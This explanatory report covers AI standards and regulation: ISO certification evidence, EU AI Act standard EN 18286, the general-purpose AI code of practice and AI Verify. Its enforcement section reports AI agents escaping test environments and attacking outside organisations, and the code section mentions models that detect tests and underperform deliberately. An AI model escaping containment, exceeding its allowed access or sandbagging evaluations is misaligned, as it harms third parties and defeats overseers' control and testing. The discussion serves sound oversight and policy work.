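Studies that measure harm are more relevant to AI. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities subject to air-pollution rules. Facilities with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for earlier emissions, earlier compliance and the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

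Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel found a similar pattern in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (2024), a study of OHSAS 18001, a forerunner of ISO's current standard for health and safety at work. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, but certification also reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%.

Other research found much less change in certified organisations. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adoption was often ceremonial. Employees produced the documents that auditors expected, but daily work changed little. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental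 performance than those that implemented it superficially.

These results may overstate how much certification would help with AI. Governments measure many pollutants in fixed units and can punish a factory that exceeds a legal limit, even if it is certified. The mole-software company chooses its own test photographs and its own limit for missed cancers. If those photographs are easier than the ones nurses take, the software could do better on the test without making patients any safer.

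The difference between thorough and superficial implementation is probably the most useful finding for a buyer, because the certificate does not show it. The clinics could ask the supplier for its latest impact assessment for the mole software, the limits it set before testing, and an example of a problem its internal auditors found. They could also ask when the supplier last delayed a release because the software failed to meet one of those limits.

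## The first European standard under the AI Act: EN 18286

From August 2028, a company that sells the mole software in the European Union will need a quality management system that satisfies the AI Act. In 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC completed a standard for such systems, EN 18286. It is the first harmonised standard under the Act, meaning a European standard that the European Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal to support a law. Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not prove that the company has the required quality management system. EN 18286 covers how the company organises its work, and the standards for the AI system itself are still in preparation.

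### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as scoring loan applicants, marking exams and identifying people by their faces. A system for one of these uses can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts incoming documents by type. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. These products include lifts and many medical devices.

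*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, limits the term "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. In a lift, this would include software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that decides where an empty lift should wait.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a deployer, a professional user with fewer duties. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system:

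| Article | What the provider must do | Example for a credit-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Check whether it refuses women more often than men with the same finances |
| 10. Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Find out whether the loan records include recent immigrants |
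| 11. Technical documentation | Describe the system and its tests before selling it | Keep a file on each version of the model |
| 12. Record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Let the bank trace a refusal to a model version |
| 13. Transparency | Tell deployers how to use the system and where it performs badly | Warn that scores for self-employed people are less reliable |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, overrule and stop the system | Give loan officers a way to reject a score |
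| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Measure error rates and test the system with falsified applications |

Lawmakers left details of the AI Act's requirements to harmonised standards, as the EU has done for many products since 1985. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not give a figure, and Article 9 does not define an acceptable risk.

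Article 17 also requires the provider to have a written quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, and a description of staff responsibilities. The provider may adapt this system to its size but must keep the level of protection the Act requires. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the limits are lower for small companies.

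### When the provider may assess its own system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets the relevant laws. A substantial change to the system calls for a new assessment. Article 43 determines who does the checking:

- **Most uses in Annex III.** The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation. A company selling credit-scoring software therefore does not need an outside assessor.
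- **Biometrics.** The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the system requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.
- **Products under Annex I.** The provider follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product and includes the AI requirements. For the mole software, a notified body for medical devices would normally be involved.

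The rule for biometrics could apply to a commercial version of the art installation's model, because Annex III lists emotion recognition under biometrics. In that case, the provider could not choose self-assessment until harmonised standards exist for the system requirements, however thorough its questionnaire. EN 18286 does not change this, because it covers the provider's organisation and cannot replace the missing standards on data, accuracy and oversight.

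Because providers of credit-scoring software assess their own compliance, the first outsider to examine the technical documentation may be a market surveillance authority, after something has gone wrong. A bank cannot infer from the CE mark on such software that an independent body has tested it.

### How a standard gains legal effect

In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes how a draft becomes a harmonised standard. The process has six steps:

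1. **Request.** The Commission asks European standards bodies to write standards on specified subjects. They may decline.
2. **Drafting.** For AI, the work takes place in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint the experts.
3. **Public enquiry.** Anyone with an interest can comment on the finished draft through a national standards body.
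4. **Vote.** The members of CEN and CENELEC, which are the national bodies of 34 countries, vote on the text. They include bodies from outside the EU, such as those of the United Kingdom and Türkiye.
5. **Assessment.** The Commission compares the standard with the law and with its own request.
6. **Citation.** If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. The standard has no legal effect under the Act before then.

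In February 2026, seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and comment on drafts but cannot vote. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to it, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

The Commission bases its assessment on a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements should be clear and leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible. Requirements should also concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. This last criterion fits EN 18286 poorly, because Article 17 concerns the company and expressly includes its resources.

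Every harmonised standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires this annex to show which clauses a provider must follow to meet the legal requirements and to list any relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. A standard that merely refers readers to another standard cannot claim to cover the same legal requirement. If a standard's definition differs from the Act's, the Act's definition prevails.

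These rules limit what a provider can infer from a citation. Suppose a quality management standard requires a provider to have a procedure for managing risk, and a separate standard explains how to assess and reduce those risks. Following the first standard would show that the provider has a procedure, but would not create a presumption that it has met all of Article 9.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods does not get the presumption of conformity and must show that those methods satisfy the Act. Large companies have the resources to do this, but a company with ten employees may find it much easier to buy and follow the standard.

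### What EN 18286 covers

CEN and CENELEC sent a draft of EN 18286 to public enquiry in late 2025, and the final vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its citation, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October. CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, probably because the vote closed that month.

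The standard's mapping annex, Annex ZA, links it to the Act. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* identifies Article 17 as the main article for which companies can use the standard. The October 2025 draft, which appears in part in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows the list in Article 17 closely. The final version has different clause numbers, but the draft's headings show how the legal duties became parts of a management system:

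| Duty in Article 17 | Clause in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Plan how to comply with the law | 4.4 Strategy for regulatory compliance |
| Keep documents and records | 4.5 Documented information |
| Assign responsibility | 5.3 Roles, responsibility, and authorities |
| Manage resources and supply | 7.1 Resources; 9.2 Supply chain |
| Communicate with authorities and customers | 7.3 Communication |
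| Manage risks | 8.1 Actions to address risks |
| Control design and development | 8.3 Inception, design and development |
| Test and validate | 8.4 Verification and validation |
| Manage data | 8.5 Data management |
| Monitor systems after sale | 9.4 Post-market monitoring |
| Report serious incidents | 9.5 Reporting serious incidents |

A presumption of conformity depends on Annex ZA and the Commission's decision, not on similar headings. The draft also has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not mention. A provider could have to meet this clause to claim that it follows the whole standard, but not to satisfy Article 17.

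Even the presumption for Article 17 is legally uncertain. The 2024 text of Article 40, which creates the presumption for high-risk systems, refers to the section of the Act that ends with Article 15. In its 2025 request, the Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 too, but mentioned only Articles 9 to 15 when describing the presumption. It later examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently considers one possible. A provider that plans to rely on EN 18286 in a dispute should check the current Article 40 and the citing decision with a lawyer.

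The Commission requested standards in ten areas, of which EN 18286 addresses one:

| Subject | Main article | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | EN 18228 in preparation; a working draft in October 2025 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | In preparation |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight (three areas) | 12, 13 and 14 | In preparation |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (three areas) | 15 | In preparation |
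| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | In preparation |

Article 11, on technical documentation, has no area of its own. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it fully in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on product documentation, but a provider should still check that Annex ZA lists Article 11 before relying on the standard for it.

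With EN 18286, a credit-scoring company can now organise its testing with more legal certainty. It does not yet have a harmonised standard for deciding whether its data are representative or its error rate is low enough, because the standards on the system itself are unfinished. Until they are finished, CEN and CENELEC's announcement that "This standard changes everything" is an exaggeration.

The accuracy standard could matter most to buyers. The Commission wants it to require providers to choose and declare accuracy metrics and measure the results reliably. It also wants the standard to set specific metrics and levels for certain systems "where justified". "Accuracy" here means a system's ability to do its intended job, and the share of correct answers is only one possible measure. If JTC 21 sets levels for particular uses, buyers may finally have a minimum level to check against. If it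 only tells providers how to choose their own levels, buyers will get better documentation, but the seller will still have set the limit.

### Why the Commission wanted more than ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the existing management-system standard, for Article 17 but rejected it. It found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems. A company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore need another standard.

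| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Organisations that provide or use AI | Organisations that provide AI systems |
| Aim | Help an organisation manage AI in line with its objectives | Help a provider meet the legal requirements for its systems |
| Meaning of risk | The effect of uncertainty, starting from the organisation's objectives | The probability and severity of harm, including harm to fundamental rights |
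| Source of the main requirements | The standard, the organisation's policies and its own risk criteria | The AI Act and the standard |
| Role under the Act | No presumption of conformity | Cited for quality management |

Risk has different meanings in ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and the difference can change a company's decision. Suppose a credit-scoring company learns that its model wrongly rejects a few hundred people a year from a small ethnic group. Few of them complain, and correcting the model would delay a profitable contract. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would judge the remaining risk by its own criteria. Under the Act, it must reduce the risk of discrimination even if it would lose no customers by leaving the model as it is.

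The draft of EN 18286 covers two kinds of risk in separate clauses. One deals with threats to how the management system functions, such as the departure of the only employee who knows how to report incidents. The other, in the part on the product, deals with the risks AI systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft also defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, so a company with satisfied customers could still have a quality problem.

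EN 18286 is also more closely linked to particular AI systems than ISO/IEC 42001 is. The draft describes a management system that can relate directly to one or more AI systems the provider intends to sell or put into service. A company can leave a product out of the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of high-risk AI to have a quality management system, and leaving a high-risk product out of that system does not exempt the provider.

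The new text creates extra work for companies that sell worldwide, but CEN and CENELEC have tried to limit that work. The draft has annexes that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can identify relevant procedures it already has. The draft also lets medical device makers add the new requirements to their existing quality systems instead of building separate ones.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 does not set a maximum rate of missed melanomas, so a market surveillance authority could not use it to determine what the limit should have been. The authority could still challenge a 15% limit under the Act more easily than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could, because the authority can ask whether the product itself meets the legal requirements.

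### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final Act and set a deadline of 31 August, about ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

The delay arose partly because JTC 21 had to write requirements for a fast-changing technology while lawmakers were still changing the text those requirements were meant to support. In February 2025, Commission staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

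In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. This was a sensible way to save time, but it gave fewer people a say in the late decisions.

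Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, of 8 July 2026, moved providers' deadline for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They give the same weight to member states' delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

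The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final dates are fixed, which gives companies more certainty, but the duties could still begin before all the standards are ready. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. If CEN and CENELEC adopted the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission cited them as quickly, a credit-scoring company would have about eight months to apply them. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to renew it if some drafts are late again.

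Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the postponement solves much, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". The extra time helps providers that are willing to comply but do not know what authorities will accept. It does little for providers whose main complaint is the cost of the duties, because they will still have to meet most of them in 2027 or 2028.

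### The dispute over who writes the standards

Private organisations write harmonised standards, but companies can use those standards to show that they obey the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committees' minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the representation of other interests.

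In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged to the group that industry still made up the majority of participants, and defended this as a consequence of the nature of technical standards. A year later, however, it told the Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 had shown that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21.

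The two statements are hard to reconcile from public information, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login and the Commission's reply does not give the number of respondents. The membership may have changed, or the questionnaire may have used different categories. An "independent" expert could also be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the demand for disclosure matters. Even an accurate count would not measure influence, because a company can pay an engineer to work on a draft for weeks, while a charity's only expert may have to choose between meetings.

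There is better evidence that other groups took part in EN 18286 itself. Its working group has a convenor from Small Business Standards, which represents small companies. CEN and CENELEC say that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to the text from the beginning. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standardisation activities, and gives the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

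The Commission's main defence is that the work needs people who build AI systems. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would therefore exclude employees of AI providers. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a weaker one against disclosing them. A committee could include an engineer from a large AI company and still make the engineer's employer public. The code of conduct currently bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent in certain circumstances.

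The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open and made several suggestions, which she cannot force the Commission to follow.

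Her findings answer the charge that the Commission neglected its supervisory duties, but not the question of whether companies have too much influence on the drafts. Settling that would require evidence about who proposed particular clauses and whose objections the committee rejected, and much of that evidence is in documents that outsiders cannot see.

### Paid access and the 2024 court ruling

Standards bodies normally sell their standards, which makes it costly for a small provider to learn how to comply. A person who was refused a loan would also have to pay to find out what a credit-scoring company should have done. The sales help to finance the standards bodies, so publishing the standards for free would require another source of funding.

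On 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. It reasoned that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law is. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought the case after asking the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety.

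The Commission accepts that the ruling applies to AI standards once it has cited them. Since 14 October 2026, readers have therefore been able to ask the Commission for access to EN 18286 on this basis. Bookshops and national standards bodies are not obliged to give the standard away. The October 2025 draft had no normative references (other documents that a reader must follow to apply the standard), so its readers would not have needed to obtain a second standard.

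The ruling is less helpful to people who want to influence a standard before it takes effect. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court took no position on whether there is an overriding public interest in such documents. The public enquiry gives people one opportunity to comment, but by then the committee has already made many of the important choices.

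### Value judgements left to engineers

In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, calls for a rule against using standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. It also wants product laws to be detailed enough that standards bodies have little discretion in interpreting them.

A standard on data or bias shows why this is difficult. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy men and 6% of creditworthy women. If JTC 21 sets a maximum difference between these rates, a private committee decides a question of equality. If it sets no maximum, each provider decides for its own product, at least until an authority or court intervenes.

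The Commission's checklist for standards bodies does not resolve this, because it rules out both interpreting legal requirements and leaving room for arbitrary choices. A numerical limit would reduce arbitrary choices but interpret the law, while a general instruction to keep differences "appropriate" would avoid interpreting the law but leave room for arbitrary choices.

The Commission replies that it checks every standard against the Act and that Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Its request also requires CEN and CENELEC to obtain expertise in fundamental rights. The draft of EN 18286 has an informative annex on consulting interested parties about those rights, which offers guidance but adds no requirements. A provider could consult people its system had wrongly refused, but would still have to decide how much weight to give their views.

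The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposes that the Commission write common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards do not cover. Article 41 of the Act allows such specifications in certain circumstances, and they too can give a presumption of conformity. The Commission, a public institution, would then decide what difference between men and women is acceptable, but it would need much the same technical expertise as JTC 21. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

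## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Many AI products run on a model that another company trained. The clinics with the mole software might also buy an assistant that drafts letters to patients, from a small firm that pays OpenAI or Google for access to a model. The AI Act has separate rules for the makers of such general-purpose models. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with them. Companies have to obey the rules even if they choose not to sign the code.

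Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 1,400 participants and 40 workshops, according to the European Commission. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

### The duties behind the code

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give information to authorities and to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes extra duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Act currently presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations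 (basic arithmetic steps).

The Act's text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, gives providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

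These duties depend on how capable the model is, not on what people use it for, so they cover a powerful model even if its customers only use it to write letters. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Three chapters

The transparency chapter applies to all general-purpose models and includes a form for documenting them. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* explains that authorities see the part of the documentation meant for them only if they request it and state a legal basis. Open-source models don't need this documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

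The copyright chapter commits signatories to adopting a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. A company could follow this chapter and still infringe copyright, because the chapter's measures do not affect the duty to obey copyright law.

The safety and security chapter is by far the most demanding of the code's three chapters and concerns only models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides it into ten commitments.

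### From a risk to a release decision

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

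It then analyses each risk, partly through model evaluations. Suppose a tester asks a new model to break into a hospital's network and the model refuses. The refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards, but an attacker might find a way round them. The code therefore requires testers to match the skills and tools of realistic attackers and, where appropriate, to have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also guard against a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations.

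Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four required risks, it sets its own measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify the tiers and leave a safety margin for errors in testing.

Suppose developer A considers cyber risk unacceptable without extra safeguards once a model can break into a small company's network unaided, while developer B sets the limit at a well-defended bank's network. If a model can break into the small company's network but not the bank's, developer A has to add safeguards before release, but developer B may not have to. Both limits are measurable, and the code does not specify which is right.

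If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It could filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or give access only to vetted customers. It must also protect the model from theft, including by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download.

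The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must submit to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The public gets at most a summary. The report contains the evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can see what the model did. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 working days late, provided it submits an interim report first. The company does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

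### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Signatories must also have independent evaluators test the model before release. These evaluators must be financially independent of the company and outside its control. A company can skip external testing if the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model. It can also do so if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then count the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty.

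The second exception is generous because a model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the safe point of comparison even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 working days. These are advantages over an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the client can withhold source code and raw data.

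When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
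| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Commitment 8: who answers for the risk

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities. Commitment 8 of the code describes which people should hold them. A large company is presumed to satisfy its main measure if it divides the work like this:

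| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Executives whose own work can create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board on whether the process is adequate |

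The separation in the third row is the most useful part, because a head of research who wants to launch a model has a reason to play down its risks. The code also requires the company to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. It suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is staff saying in an anonymous survey that they are comfortable raising concerns.

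The commitment is detailed but still left questions open. In October 2026 the Commission published a report on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a checklist for the measure on responsibilities. A company can tick every item even if nobody listens to its chief risk officer.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April. Eight of those were no longer listed in September and one had been added, but the best-known developers were on both lists. The total is a poor measure of the code's reach because companies without a systemic-risk model can also sign.

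xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission says the code creates no new obligations. Kaplan has a point about the detail, since Article 55 does not mention the code's five random samples or chief risk officer. But companies can use other methods that satisfy the Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are also not on the list of signatories.

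### What a signature changes

If a company follows the code, the AI Office mainly checks whether it keeps its commitments. A company that doesn't follow the code must report what it has done instead and explain why that is enough, for example by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

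Signing the code gives a provider less than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard such as EN 18286. A signatory gets a recognised way to argue that it complies, but Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Article 55 lets providers rely on a code until a harmonised standard is available. The Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC concerns high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models, so the code is likely to keep this role for some time.

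### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It used these powers that same month to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv about the requests but did not name the companies.

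Two incidents from the summer soon dominated the work. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

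In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was still assessing their replies.

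Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, both of which happened during testing. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of models with systemic risk, which would make little sense if the Act excluded everything that happens in a laboratory. The answer may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

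The code addresses risks before release more clearly than the Act does. Signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, and the code's security measures include isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. But the Commission maintains that the code adds nothing to the Act's obligations. If so, a company that broke its commitment to manage risks during development could be fined only if the Act itself covers testing.

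### Can companies set their own limits?

The main criticism of the safety chapter is that each developer decides how much danger is acceptable, although most of the people who would suffer from a biological attack or a disabled power grid are not its customers. A developer under pressure to release a model has an incentive to choose developer B's limit over developer A's. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, also objects that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about evaluation results and computing power.

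Developer B does not make the final decision, because the AI Office could find that its limit fails to meet the Act and order it to reduce the risk. In September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office also receives every signatory's unredacted risk framework, so it can see when one company's limits are much looser than its competitors'.

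This is a good reply in law, but in practice it depends on whether the AI Office can find a bad limit in time, since a company may release a model before anybody there has read the full report. The office has modest resources, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, including Bengio, Samwald and one other, who all helped write the chapter and should know what it was meant to achieve.

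The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may not settle the matter, because they concern models that got out of test environments. The Commission could fine both companies without ruling on whether a risk tier was too lax. A better test would be a decision in which the Commission tells a developer that its limit is too high and explains what a lower one should look like. Other developers could then adjust their own limits.

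### Dangerous models and ordinary products

The code goes further than the other documents by requiring signatories to test what a model could do if people misused it or lost control of it, and to give the AI Office the results. NIST's Generative AI Profile lists weapons information as a risk but lets organisations decide whether to test for it. Companies that report under the Hiroshima code of conduct describe their practices but do not have to provide test results.

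Samwald and colleagues say that the safety chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, although developers should consider the software into which others are likely to build a model. The chapter therefore does not assess finished products such as the clinics' letter-writing assistant. That assistant might run on a model that is no help to terrorists and still tell a patient to come on the wrong day, or leave out the sentence saying that a mole needs urgent attention.

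The transparency chapter is more useful to the clinics, though only indirectly. The model's developer should have given the firm that built the assistant information about the model's abilities and limits. The clinics can ask the firm which version of the model it uses, what the developer told it about medical text, and whether it repeats its own tests when the developer replaces the model. To find out how often the letters are wrong, someone will have to check a sample against the patients' records.

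## Tests and certificates for a single product: AI Verify, IEEE CertifAIEd and AIUC-1

Checking the clinics' letters against patients' records would test the finished product, but such tests are harder to design than they seem. Singapore's government has worked on them since May 2022, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, released a trial version of AI Verify. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now maintains it. AI Verify consists of a list of checks on how a company builds and runs an AI system, and software that tests the model. It produces a report, whereas IEEE CertifAIEd and AIUC-1 lead to a certificate.

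### AI Verify's principles and checks

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being.

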